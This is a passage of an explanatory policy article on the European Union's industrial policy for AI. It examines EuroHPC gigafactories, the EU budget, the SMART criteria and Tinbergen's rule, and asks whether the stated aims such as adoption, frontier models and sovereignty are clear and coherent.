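# Does Europe's industrial policy for AI have clear objectives?

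## Who makes industrial policy for AI in Europe, and with what means

Industrial policy is government action meant to change what an economy produces, whether through money, purchasing, rules or ownership. The European Union (EU), a bloc of 27 countries and about 450 million people, has pursued one for artificial intelligence (AI) on a large scale since February 2025. That month Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. That sum includes private money that officials hope to attract as well as public money that they control. Two months later, the Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) set out what officials wanted to build, beginning with computing centres, whose purpose critics have questioned ever since.

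What counts as industrial policy is partly a matter of preference. In an early 2024 study of Europe, the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, included competition law and digital regulation as well as subsidies, because governments can use all of them to favour their own companies. This broad definition suits AI because Europe's best-known AI policy is a law.

The institute's researchers also describe how European industrial policy has changed since 1945. After the war, governments picked industries to back and owned many large firms. From the 1980s they mostly confined themselves to removing trade barriers and paying for research and skills, but they began to intervene again after the financial crisis of 2008. In 2012 the Commission set out to raise manufacturing from 15% to 20% of the economy, a goal that could be checked against the national accounts. The Commission did not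 mention AI in its 2015 digital strategy. By 2021 it wanted the EU to become a "world-class hub for AI", a goal that is harder to check.

### The instruments

The simplest instrument is a grant, money that the recipient does not pay back. Many AI grants pass through EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which pools EU and national money for supercomputers and AI computing centres. In April 2026 it offered about €25 million to consortia that would coordinate its "AI factories", according to ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU launches call for proposals to strengthen European AI ecosystem* (2026). An AI factory is a publicly funded supercomputer site with support staff for companies and researchers who use AI.

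Governments can also act as customers. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories, much larger centres that private consortia will build and run. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC and several states will buy computing time from the winners. Its term for this role is "anchor customer", a buyer who commits early and for years so that banks and investors will put up the rest of the money.

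In 2025 the Commission planned to use both guarantees and equity. It wanted to draw private investors into the gigafactories with guarantees that the EU budget would cover part of their losses if a project failed. It also suggested that investment funds backed by the European Innovation Council Fund, a public investor in young companies, could buy shares in firms that develop new AI models.

Under a system unique to the EU, a national government that wants to give a company a large subsidy must first get the Commission's approval, because otherwise the richest governments could outbid the others and distort the common market. In December 2023 the Commission let seven countries give up to €1.2 billion to cloud computing projects at 19 companies, including SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The Commission spent no money itself, but it could have blocked the aid. Smaller countries have reason to watch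 how it uses this power, because France and Germany accounted for nearly four-fifths of approved state aid in figures published in early 2023, as the AI Now Institute noted.

Rules cost the public budget least. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers face one set of obligations across the EU instead of 27, and the Commission has argued that people must trust AI before companies can use it widely. A newer proposal would set common procedures for building data centres, which the Commission hopes will triple Europe's capacity in five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* page.

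### Who decides what

The Commission drafts EU laws and budgets and carries them out, but it cannot pass them. Most laws need the approval of both the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, which is made up of national ministers. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is now going through this process and needs the agreement of both.

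Under the treaty articles on joint undertakings, the Council alone decides EuroHPC's rules, after asking Parliament for an opinion. National governments therefore approved the legal basis for the gigafactories, Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). The Commission sent its proposal in July 2025, national officials met six times to go through it, and the Council adopted the text on 16 January 2026. The officials also changed the proposal to allow a gigafactory to be spread over several sites, or even several countries, so long as one site reaches full size, according to a progress note, Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025).

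The same governments also have power over the policy because they help fund it. The EU may pay at most 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. One or more participating states must at least match that, and the private consortium pays the rest and the running costs. The regulation requires a government to promise its share before the call opens, but in practice some commitments have taken longer. On 5 November 2026, three months into the tender, EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the two lots to 4 February 2027. It did so to let all member states finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

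EuroHPC's Governing Board, on which the Commission and the participating states vote, will choose the winners with help from outside experts and a financial institution. The board also sets the terms on which researchers and companies get the EU's share of computing time. The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, has agreed with the Commission to help consortia turn their plans into projects that a bank would finance, and may lend some of the money itself, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*.

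Officials write the strategy, ministers pass the law, and most of the money comes from elsewhere, so a company could reasonably ask five different offices what a gigafactory is for.

### A small budget on a long cycle

The EU budget is €160–180 billion a year, about 1% of the bloc's national income, while national public spending averages nearly 50%, according to the European Parliament's *All you need to know about the EU’s long-term budget*. The European Commission's *FACT CHECK on the EU budget* compares it to the national budget of Poland, or 30% of Germany's. (Parliament's officials put it well below Poland's; the two institutions evidently count differently.) The Commission also cannot spend the money entirely as it chooses. National authorities jointly manage more than half of it, 56% by Parliament's count and 68% by the Commission's, and the EU may not run a deficit to increase it.

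The EU budget's timing is as much of a constraint as its size. Governments and Parliament agree a spending framework for seven years at a time, with a ceiling for each broad heading, and each year's budget has to fit under those ceilings. They agreed the current framework, which ends in 2027, in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A revision in 2024 added €64.6 billion, but for purposes that included Ukraine and migration as well as strategic technologies. Anyone who wanted billions for AI in 2025 had to take them from other spending or wait for the next framework in 2028.

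Waiting means competing for money in the EU's next long-term budget. The European Commission has proposed €1.98 trillion for 2028–2034, or 1.26% of national income. *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget* (Wahl, 2026) explains that the Commission wants to send less money to member states for farming and poorer regions and spend more on competitiveness. Parliament and the countries that benefit from the farming and regional programmes have defended them. Every government must agree to the final figure, and Parliament can then accept or reject the deal but not amend it.

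National leaders have not yet agreed on the EU's next seven-year budget. On 27 November 2026 they ended more than 12 hours of talks without settling even the total, according to the Associated Press report *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (ABC News, 2026). António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had proposed a compromise of €1.78 trillion, according to *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). They will try again on 17 and 18 December. If there is no deal by the end of 2027, the current budget's ceilings stay in force.

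EuroHPC JU expects most of the public money for the AI gigafactories to come from the EU's next budget framework, which has not been passed, though consortia are already bidding for the contracts. The German broadcaster DW (2026) put the public share at €10 billion. Only about €1 billion from the EU is firm so far, and member states are expected to match it, according to *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis by the digital policy think tank Open Future.

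### What the money buys

The AI industry comes in layers, and companies in each layer buy or rent from the one beneath.

- Chips are the processors that do the arithmetic. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones.
- Data centres are the buildings that house the chips, with the electricity, cooling and cabling that they need.
- Cloud companies rent out computing capacity over the internet. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.
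- Models are the trained systems themselves, such as OpenAI's GPT series or those of the French company Mistral.
- Applications are products that someone has built on a model, such as a tool that drafts a doctor's notes.

Success in one layer does not guarantee success in another. A gigafactory adds data centres in Europe, but the Commission has signed letters of intent for the chips with the American suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*.

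What the computers will be used for also matters. To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. This takes thousands of chips working as one machine, often for months, and the developer does it once for each new model. A company may then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for a particular job. Engineers call running the finished model inference, and it happens every time somebody uses the model. A single request needs little computing, but requests arrive day and night, and the total grows with the number of users.

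A government that wants a European frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available, needs a great deal of training capacity in one place. If it mainly wants hospitals and manufacturers to use AI, it needs dependable capacity for running models, which could come from anywhere. The Council of the European Union did not choose between these aims when it defined a gigafactory as a facility for the "complete lifecycle, from development to large-scale inference". That may be sensible, because the same chips can often do both jobs and demand is hard to predict, but it leaves open how to divide the computing time.

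Compute, as this processing capacity is usually called, is expensive mainly because developers need so much of it. The largest AI factories have up to 25,000 advanced processors, and the European Commission planned more than 100,000 for a gigafactory. In November 2025 the Council of the European Union's indicative estimate was €3–5 billion per site. By the following summer the Commission's figure was at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). For a site with 100,000 processors, that is €40,000 to €50,000 per processor. The machines also lose value quickly because newer chips do the same work for less. The whole programme would cost some €30 billion in public and private money, equal to at least a sixth of the EU's total annual spending.

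### The main steps so far

The table lists the measures that come up most often in arguments about European AI policy. Only some of them carry money.

| Date | Measure | Who issued it | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Coordinated Plan on AI | Commission, with member states | A first joint plan for EU and national AI policy |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | Parliament and Council | Common rules for AI systems, with duties that rise with risk |
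| September 2024 | Draghi report | Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank | Advice to the Commission on Europe's competitiveness |
| February 2025 | InvestAI | Ursula von der Leyen, for the Commission | A drive to mobilise €200 billion for AI |
| April 2025 | AI Continent Action Plan | European Commission | A programme for computing, data, adoption, skills and simpler rules |
| October 2025 | Apply AI Strategy | Commission | A plan to spread the use of AI in industry and public services |
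| January 2026 | Regulation 2026/150 | Council of the European Union | The legal basis for public support to gigafactories |
| June 2026 | Cloud and AI Development Act | European Commission | A proposed law on cloud computing and data centres, not yet in force |
| July 2026 | Gigafactory call | EuroHPC JU | A tender for up to seven gigafactories |

On its page for that last item, EuroHPC JU gives the "overall objective" as selecting consortia to run the gigafactories and sell it computing time. It will meet that objective when it picks the winners. It also expects the gigafactories to strengthen European industry and ensure the EU's "competitiveness and sovereignty as an AI Continent", but that summary gives no date or measure for either. A tender notice is an odd place to look for a strategy, but taxpayers could ask of any spending in the table what it is meant to achieve and whether anyone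 would know if it had.

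## What makes a policy objective clear, and a set of objectives coherent

Suppose a public agency spends €500 million on a data centre for small manufacturers. The centre opens in 2028 with 10,000 processors. Within two years, 3,000 firms rent time on it, mostly to run models that spot faulty parts or plan production. By 2032, those firms produce more per hour of work than they would have without it. The figures are invented, but most real programmes follow a similar sequence, and officials can declare success at any point in it.

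The €500 million is the instrument, the means the government uses. The working data centre is an output, which the agency can more or less guarantee by paying its contractors. Higher productivity is an outcome, a change outside the programme that depends on thousands of people the agency does not control. The firms' use of the centre falls between output and outcome. An objective is the change the government wants to bring about, in this case higher productivity among small manufacturers. A target gives that objective a number and a date, such as output per hour 5% higher by 2032 than it would otherwise have been.

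These distinctions matter most when something goes wrong. The agency can deliver its full output without attracting any firms, and usage figures can be high even though productivity has not changed.

Outputs are convenient to measure, but officials also have a legitimate reason to prefer them. Productivity also depends on energy prices and export orders, so the effect of one data centre might not show up in national statistics even if it is real. To detect it, an evaluator would have to compare firms that got access with similar firms that did not, and plan the comparison before the centre opened. Measures that fall between outputs and outcomes can be gamed. If the target is 3,000 registered firms, the easiest way to reach it is to sign up firms that log in only once.

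### The Commission's own standard

Nobody has to invent a standard for judging the Commission, because it has written one for itself. Under the European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021), officials who assess a major initiative should identify its objectives, how ambitious they are, the trade-offs between them and the criteria for judging success. The details are in a companion handbook, the European Commission's *Better regulation toolbox* (2023), which recommends five tests under the acronym SMART:

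- Specific: the objective is precise enough that different people will not read it differently.
- Measurable: it describes a future state that someone can verify, with a number or at least a scoring scale.
- Achievable: the level is realistic, and officials can justify it.
- Relevant: it links directly to the problem and its root causes.
- Time-bound: it has a fixed date or period.

Relevance depends on what the Commission calls the intervention logic, a chain that runs from a problem to its causes, then to specific objectives, and finally to options for action. A data centre is a reasonable option if small manufacturers lag because they cannot get computing power, but it will not help much if they lag because nobody on the staff knows what to do with an AI model, however precisely officials specify the number of processors. Because objectives come before options, officials should word specific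 objectives broadly enough to leave every serious option open. "Build a data centre" does not meet this requirement because it names the option.

The toolbox also sorts objectives by level. General objectives are the broad aims of the EU treaties, specific ones are what a particular policy should achieve, and operational ones are the deliverables of particular actions. The toolbox's example is a law on protective equipment such as helmets and gloves. The law's general objective is to protect users better, one specific objective is to ensure that products that protect against high risks are of high quality, and one operational objective is to remove inconsistencies from a list of such products. The example is slightly awkward because none of its objectives has a number or a date.

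The Commission's guidelines are internal instructions, not law, and officials can request an exemption, for instance when there is a political imperative to move quickly. New legislation generally needs general, specific and operational objectives, but a strategy paper that sets out broad policy needs only the first two. The *AI Continent Action Plan* of 2025 therefore breaks no rule if it has no operational objectives.

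In practice the Commission often skips the impact assessment, the study that should accompany a major proposal and normally sets out its objectives. ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law charity, cites a count by the European Parliament's researchers that found 62 of 80 legislative proposals since December 2024 had no impact assessment, although 25 of those 62 had or would get a shorter staff analysis. Even when there is an assessment, the objectives can be poorly defined. *2028-2034 MFF*, a European Parliament briefing on a proposed single market and customs programme, found the objectives relevant but not specific, measurable, achievable or time-bound, so they met only one of the five criteria in the Commission's own handbook. This finding concerns a customs programme and is not direct evidence about AI policy.

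The standard is changing. The European Commission's *Better regulation* page lists a newer edition of the toolbox, from December 2025. Both documents were due for further revision in the months after the publication of EEB's *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026), a statement by a federation of environmental groups.

### One instrument, two targets

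An objective can pass all five tests and still be unreachable because of the other objectives set alongside it. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, the economist Jan Tinbergen (1952) started from the desired effects and solved for the policy, whereas economists usually start from a policy and work out its effects. This approach led to Tinbergen's rule, that to reach a set of independent targets, a government needs at least as many independent instruments.

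The reason is ordinary algebra. Let *x* be the money that a government spends on a computing centre, in billions of euros. Each billion buys *a* processors and attracts *b* firms, and the government wants *P* processors and *F* firms:

*ax* = *P*, so *x* = *P*/*a*

*bx* = *F*, so *x* = *F*/*b*

One value of *x* can satisfy both lines only if *P*/*a* happens to equal *F*/*b*. In general it does not.

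In an invented example, a government wants 100,000 processors and 5,000 firms, and each billion euros it spends on a computing centre buys 20,000 processors and attracts 500 firms. Spending €5 billion would meet the processor target but attract only half the firms. Attracting all the firms would take €10 billion and buy twice as many processors as the government wanted. A second instrument, advisers who help firms adopt AI, adds 2,500 firms per billion euros and no processors. With €5 billion for the centre and €1 billion for advisers, the government hits both targets.

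If a surplus of processors is acceptable, the government could treat both targets as minimums and spend the €10 billion. That would cost €4 billion more than necessary, and it would be impossible with a budget of €6 billion.

The second instrument must be independent of the first. Suppose it were an electricity subsidy for the same centre, and it raised processors and firms in the same proportion as before. The government would then have two instruments but still couldn't change one target without changing the other. The full condition, as Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) put it in *The theory of economic policy*, is that the instruments must be sufficient in number and able to produce separate effects.

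Tinbergen distinguished inconsistent policies, whose targets contradict one another given the means available, from indeterminate ones, whose targets the policymaker has to specify more exactly. Critics of European AI policy tend to allege both faults at once. An aim such as "competitiveness" contradicts almost no other aim, but nearly any spending is compatible with it, so it does little to help an official choose between two applications for one grant.

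*Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design* (del Rio and Howlett, 2013) argues that the Tinbergen rule has little use in any but the simplest cases, because real instruments interact across several policy areas and governments, sometimes helping and sometimes undermining each other. It adds that Tinbergen knew this and expected most real policies to mix instruments. Comparing the number of Europe's aims with the number of its programmes would therefore be a poor test of its policy. The rule is still a useful check on any promise that one data centre will deliver sovereignty, growth, better science and regional balance, all at levels chosen in advance.

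When a government has too few instruments, it can follow the approach of another Dutch economist, Henri Theil. As Acocella and colleagues explain, the policymaker stops insisting on exact targets and maximises a preference function, a formula that weights each aim against the others. There is then always a best available policy, but someone must first choose the weights.

### Three projects and three sets of weights

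Suppose a government has money for one of three projects: a very large site for training models, ten regional sites for running them, or a research laboratory that builds open models, which anyone may download and run. The government wants frontier capability, the use of AI by ordinary firms, and technological sovereignty, which is the ability to obtain, run and control key technology without depending on a foreign government or company. Experts score each project from 0 to 10 on each of these three aims. The scores below are invented.

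| Project | Frontier capability | Use by firms | Sovereignty | Total if frontier capability counts for 60% | Total if use by firms counts for 60% | Total if sovereignty counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large training site | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Ten regional sites | 2 | 9 | 5 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Open-model laboratory | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

In every total, the other two aims count for 20% each. The training site's first total, for example, is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8.

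The ranking of the projects depends on which objective gets the most weight, even though the experts' assessments of the projects stay the same. If it is frontier capability, the training site comes first, the laboratory second and the regional sites last. If it is use by firms, the order reverses. If it is sovereignty, the laboratory comes first.

Using equal weights is still a choice. It gives the laboratory 5.7 and the other two 5.3 each, so the government would fund the laboratory, even if no minister wanted it most. Splitting the money three ways is also a choice of weights, and may be the worst option if a third of a training site is too small to train anything near the frontier.

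Small differences in weights can also change which project ranks first. If sovereignty is held at 20% of the total, the training site ranks above the regional sites once frontier capability reaches about 38%. A government that cannot decide whether frontier capability deserves 35% or 42% has therefore not chosen between the two projects, even if it has announced its priorities.

If ministers don't state the weights, whoever writes the scoring rules chooses them. That may well be an official or consultant several levels down who sees the task as drafting. EuroHPC's tender for gigafactories also has scoring rules. The European Commission's *Better regulation toolbox* covers ways to expose this problem. It includes tools on multi-criteria decision analysis, the family of methods to which the table belongs, and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see whether the answer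 changes.

### Three places where a policy can fail to fit together

Researchers at RIFS (2025), a sustainability institute in Potsdam, call policies coherent to the degree that their aims and measures help one another, or at least conflict less often, both on paper and in practice. In *The purpose of policy portfolios*, Migone and Howlett (2024) use "coherence" for the fit among goals, "consistency" for the fit among tools, and "congruence" for the fit between goals and tools. The OECD uses "consistency" for making sure that objectives do not contradict each other, and "coherence" for the more demanding requirement that governments and others reinforce one another's actions. An assessment would examine much the same things under any of these definitions.

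Objectives can conflict with each other. The three aims in the table compete mainly because money is limited, so a larger budget would ease the conflict. Other conflicts would remain however much money was available. For example, a government cannot open a computing centre to every customer in the world on equal terms and also reserve it for European firms. It has to drop one aim or limit both. Calling both kinds of conflict a "trade-off" hides this difference, which matters to anyone deciding whether a larger budget would help.

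Objectives can be compatible with each other and still not fit the instruments. One example is the data centre for manufacturers who lack skilled staff. Another is a subsidy paid per processor when the aim is to get firms to use the processors, since the operator receives the same subsidy whether or not they are used.

Objectives also need to fit together across levels of government. Lenschow, Bocquillon and Carafa, in *Understanding coherence between policy spheres*, call this vertical coherence, and they call the fit between policy areas at one level horizontal coherence. Suppose the Commission wants 60% of a centre's time to go to users from other countries, while the host government wants 60% for its own. The shares add up to 120%. In the theory that Acocella and colleagues build on Tinbergen's, the result depends on who has enough policy instruments to control the system. If only the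 host does, it gets its 60%, and the Commission's policy has no effect on the split. If both do, the result is a stalemate, because the two targets cannot both be met. Both targets in this example are clear, and that clarity can make the conflict between levels of government sharper.

State aid is a real example. Each government's subsidies may meet all of its own objectives and still leave the single market worse off. One chapter of LUHNIP's *EU Industrial Policy Report 2024* (2024), a collection from a research centre at Luiss University in Rome, covers the loosening of EU limits on national subsidies and the risk that these subsidies will fragment the single market.

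Migone and Howlett point out that even a superbly made policy can degenerate over time as governments add measures to it, and that replacing all the measures is not always possible. Incoherence is therefore weak evidence of bad planning, since one would expect it in a policy that several Commissions and 27 governments have been adding to since 2018.

### How firm should an objective be?

Several scholars would qualify the assumption made so far that governments should say what they want, and some would reject it.

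In a 2018 report for the European Commission on research "missions", the economist Mariana Mazzucato of University College London proposed that governments choose bold goals of wide public importance, give them a measurable end point and a date, and let many different projects try to reach them. The model is the Apollo programme, which had to land a man on the moon and bring him back before 1970. An AI mission in this spirit might be to halve the wait for cancer scan results in every EU country by 2032. It would include data centres only if hospitals turned out to need them. Mazzucato accepts that many projects may fail, and worries more about governments that fund a sector without giving it a direction. An old objection comes from the economist Richard Nelson, who asked in the 1970s why a country that could reach the moon could not fix its inner cities. Engineers could tell when they had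 landed, but people disagree about what a good city is, and "AI leadership" looks similarly open to dispute.

In *Economic Development as Self-Discovery* (2003), Ricardo Hausmann and Dani Rodrik argued that nobody knows in advance which goods a country can make profitably. The first entrepreneur to try pays for the experiment, but imitators share the profit if it succeeds. Too few people therefore try, which gives government a reason to support those who do. Hausmann and Rodrik were writing about developing countries, but their argument also suits AI, which can change quickly within a budget period. The EU agreed its seven-year budget in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. On this view, officials should expect to revise a goal set for seven years, because it mostly preserves their ignorance at the start.

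Supporters of vague policies sometimes borrow this argument, but the approach in Rodrik's *Industrial Policy for the Twenty-First Century* (2004) requires more precision than most strategies offer. Rodrik accepted that governments would back some losers, but he wanted clear benchmarks for success and failure, and an end date for every subsidy. For him, failure meant continuing a programme after the evidence had turned against it. A policy's goals may change, but officials have to write down beforehand what would count as a bad result.

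In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract, and learn what they prefer only by choosing between real options that differ a little. Most ministers could not give sensible percentage weights to sovereignty and adoption, for example, but they might be able to decide whether to move €200 million from one to the other. For Lindblom, the test of a good policy was that people agreed on it, even if they disagreed about why. His example was old-age insurance in the United States, which liberals supported to strengthen federal welfare and conservatives supported to weaken union demands for private pensions. He feared large steps that nobody could correct. By that standard, a gigafactory costing €4–5 billion is harder to defend than a series of smaller centres, because officials can learn from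 each one before they commit to the next.

Ambiguity can also help a policy get passed. Richard Matland, in a 1995 article on how governments carry out policy, observed that clearer goals are more likely to cause conflict and that passing anything often requires vagueness. In the Council of the European Union, a government that wants a European frontier model, another that wants a data centre in a poor region and a third that mainly wants fewer American suppliers can all vote for an "AI continent". Without agreement, there would be no programme. This is a persuasive explanation of why EU texts read as they do, but a weaker defence of them. Matland also expected that results under an ambiguous policy would depend heavily on which local actors took part and what resources they had. The disagreement therefore remains, but moves to implementation, where fewer people can observe it.

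Given these views, the case for demanding a single permanent numerical target for European AI is weak, but the case for precision when money is handed out is fairly strong. A vague summit declaration can do little harm, and Lindblom and Matland would say it can do some good. But whoever awards a grant or allocates computing time has to weigh the objectives against each other, whether or not the weights are published.

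### Four questions for any programme

1. What change does the government want? The answer should describe firms, hospitals, laboratories or households, and "a data centre" is not an answer.
2. For whom? A large AI developer and a small manufacturer may both count as European industry, and a programme can help one without touching the other.
3. How will anyone measure it, and by when? The date may be a review date, after which officials change the goal. That is enough to satisfy Rodrik.
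4. What will the government give up for it? This could be money for another aim, speed, or a region's share.

The Commission's 2012 goal of a 20% share for manufacturing meets some of these criteria better than others. The change, the measure and the date, 2020, were clear. It was much less clear which firms or workers should benefit, or which other sectors should make up a smaller share of the economy, as some would have to if manufacturing's share rose.

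## What Europe says it wants from AI

In 2012, EU officials aimed to raise manufacturing to 20% of the EU's output by a fixed date, so anyone can check whether they succeeded. According to the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), manufacturing generates about 14% of output, slightly less than when the goal was set. Most of what European leaders have published about AI since then is harder to check.

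### Shifting emphasis, 2024 to 2026

Many of today's aims go back to the report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi wrote for von der Leyen in September 2024. Draghi noted that American developers had built about 70% of the foundation models (the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT) that had appeared since 2017. He thought it was too late to create European rivals to the largest American cloud companies and that trying would draw money away from industries with better prospects, although Europe still needed some cloud services of its own for sensitive data. For AI, he recommended more computing power for developers and a plan to promote "vertical" uses, meaning AI built into particular industries such as cars, energy and medicines.

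At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen said that global leadership was still "up for grabs" and that she wanted Europe to build on its industrial know-how, scientific cooperation and open-source AI. In its AI Continent Action Plan that April, the European Commission wrote that success would require "leadership both in developing and using AI". It planned work in five areas: computing, data, adoption in strategic sectors, skills, and easier compliance with the AI Act. It named fourteen strategic sectors "amongst others", from aerospace to the creative industries, and added the public sector. Its further ambition for the gigafactories was "leading the next wave of advanced AI models", which it expected to approach artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities across many tasks.

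The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 is mainly about adoption. The European Commission asked companies and public bodies to follow an "AI first policy", considering AI when they have a problem to solve and building on European products. It put around €1 billion into these actions. But the Commission also called European models with cutting-edge capabilities "a priority", and announced EU-wide competitions to develop open frontier models, with free time on public supercomputers for the projects.

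In the *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, her annual September speech on the Commission's priorities, von der Leyen (2025) described a Europe fighting for its "ability to determine our destiny for ourselves". She said European AI was crucial to that independence, according to heise online's *Resilience 2.0*. She also presented new technologies, including AI, as a pillar of economic revival, though Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to capitalise on development of artificial intelligence* pointed out that the speech contained no new initiatives.

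A year later she told Parliament, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology". She argued that Europe could still get the greatest value from it in factories, hospitals and farming. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions*, called this a major shift. Strictly speaking, the two speeches are compatible, since a European AI industry could consist of firms that adapt other people's models. The 2026 speech is much harder to reconcile with the Action Plan's ambition to lead the next wave.

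The new emphasis lasted about two months. On 13 November 2026, after a leaders' meeting in Dublin, von der Leyen estimated that Europe needed €500 billion of investment for purposes that included its own top models, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) gives the same sum as the cost of "broader technological sovereignty ambitions". By the end of the month, it also covered energy and the mining of minerals for chips, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). Reporters may have shortened her remarks differently, but a single estimate that includes both mining and AI models gives little idea of how much she wants to spend on either.

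There may be a good reason for the change. NewsIreland.EU linked it to American restrictions on foreign access to advanced models and to China's proposed export controls. A government that fears losing access to the best models has to think about supply, not only about how to use them. Von der Leyen warned that reliance on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others". On 30 November she also received a report from Jim Hagemann Snabe, a businessman and the Commission's envoy for industrial AI. His view that "the winner will not be the region with the most powerful AI" was closer to her September speech.

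### Six aims and four questions

Across these texts and speeches, six aims recur. The table puts to each the four questions from the end of the previous section.

| Aim | What change? | For whom? | What measure and date? | What gives way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Higher productivity, and a smaller gap with the United States and China | European industry, especially "strategic" sectors | None specific to AI | Not stated |
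| Adoption | More firms and public bodies use AI | Small and medium-sized firms, a long list of sectors, public services | 75% of firms by 2030, on one reading; nothing comparable for public services | Not stated |
| European frontier models | Developers in Europe match the leading models | Developers first, then industry and government | None | Not stated in 2025; in September 2026 von der Leyen treated the aim itself as optional |
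| Scientific leadership | Better AI research, and more discoveries made with AI | Researchers | A pilot of RAISE, a scheme to pool research resources, by 2026 | Not stated |
| Trustworthy AI | AI that is safe and respects fundamental rights | Everyone in the EU | Dates for applying the AI Act, but no measure of harm or trust | Some cost to developers, which the Commission wants to reduce |
| Independence | Less reliance on foreign suppliers | Firms and governments | 15% of the world's AI computing by 2030, an indirect measure | Not stated |

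Adoption is the clearest of these aims, because it at least has a number that people can debate. It is also fairly clear who should benefit. The European Commission has said that many small firms find AI too complicated or expensive and that products on the market suit larger companies, so small firms need impartial advice. To provide it, the Commission relies on more than 250 European Digital Innovation Hubs, local offices that help firms with technology. But it also wants the hubs to promote European AI products. If a bakery asks a hub which system to buy and the best one is not European, these two goals conflict. Officials have not told the hubs which should come first.

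The strategy's intended outcome is easiest to picture in health. The European Commission wants a network of AI-equipped screening centres to detect heart disease and cancer earlier in patients, including those in places that lack specialists. An annex to the strategy lists the Commission's actions with a target date for each. Readers can learn from those dates when to expect the network, but not how many more tumours doctors should find early, or by when.

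Trustworthy AI is an unusual aim because its main instrument, the AI Act, is already law. The Commission has argued that safety rules will be a selling point for European products. Companies have also told it that uncertainty about those rules is slowing them down, so it promised guidelines. In her *State of the Union 2026* speech (European Commission, 2026), von der Leyen extended the aim to the most capable foreign models. She plans to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support their efforts to "pace the frontier". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has in effect asked for a way to measure the aim. He told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and a plan for dealing with a system that nobody could show to be under human control.

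The column on what would be given up when aims conflict is nearly empty. Few governments announce what they are willing to give up, so this is weak evidence against the Commission in particular. Still, the strategies offer little help to an official who has to choose between two of these aims.

### What the targets measure

The adoption target is the best-known number in European AI policy, and people often misquote it. The Digital Decade programme, a law that Parliament and the Council passed in December 2022, set a target for at least 75% of EU firms to take up "one or more" of cloud computing, big data and AI by 2030. A firm that rents online storage therefore counts towards the target even if it has never used AI. By 2023, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had found that about 45% of firms bought cloud services.

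Most people in Brussels nevertheless read the figure as 75% for AI alone. Draghi did so when he contrasted it with the roughly 11% of firms that then used AI, and the Commission tracks the three technologies separately in its annual progress reports. On that reading, the EU is far behind. According to Eurostat, 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, and 20% did in 2025. To reach 75% by 2030, adoption would have to rise by 11 percentage points a year, compared with 6.5 points between 2024 and 2025, which was a fairly good year. National rates also vary widely, from 42% in Denmark to about 5% in Romania. The EU's most precise AI target is therefore almost hopeless as most people in Brussels read it, though it is within reach as the law is worded.

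Adoption falls between an output and an outcome. Eurostat counts a firm as a user if it uses at least one AI technology from a list, so a law office that transcribes its meetings counts the same as a factory that has rebuilt its production line around machine vision. The figure helps identify countries that lag, but it doesn't measure whether firms have become more productive.

In the Action Plan, the European Commission gave an unusually complete argument for expanding data centre capacity. It said Europe had less capacity than the United States or China and relied on computers elsewhere, partly because permits often took more than 48 months, suitable sites were scarce and access to power was limited. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would address those obstacles, with the aim of at least tripling capacity in five to seven years (by 2030 to 2032). This follows the sequence in the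 Commission's own handbook, from problem to cause to objective to action, but tripling capacity is still an output rather than an outcome. The Commission added that capacity should meet the needs of businesses and public administrations by 2035, which would be closer to an outcome if those needs were defined.

A newer target also involves tripling, but of something else. The EU now wants to triple its share of the world's AI computing to 15% by 2030, NewsIreland.EU reported, which implies a share of about 5% today. Suppose that world capacity grows fivefold by then. If Europe triples its own capacity, its share falls:

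5% × 3 ÷ 5 = 3%

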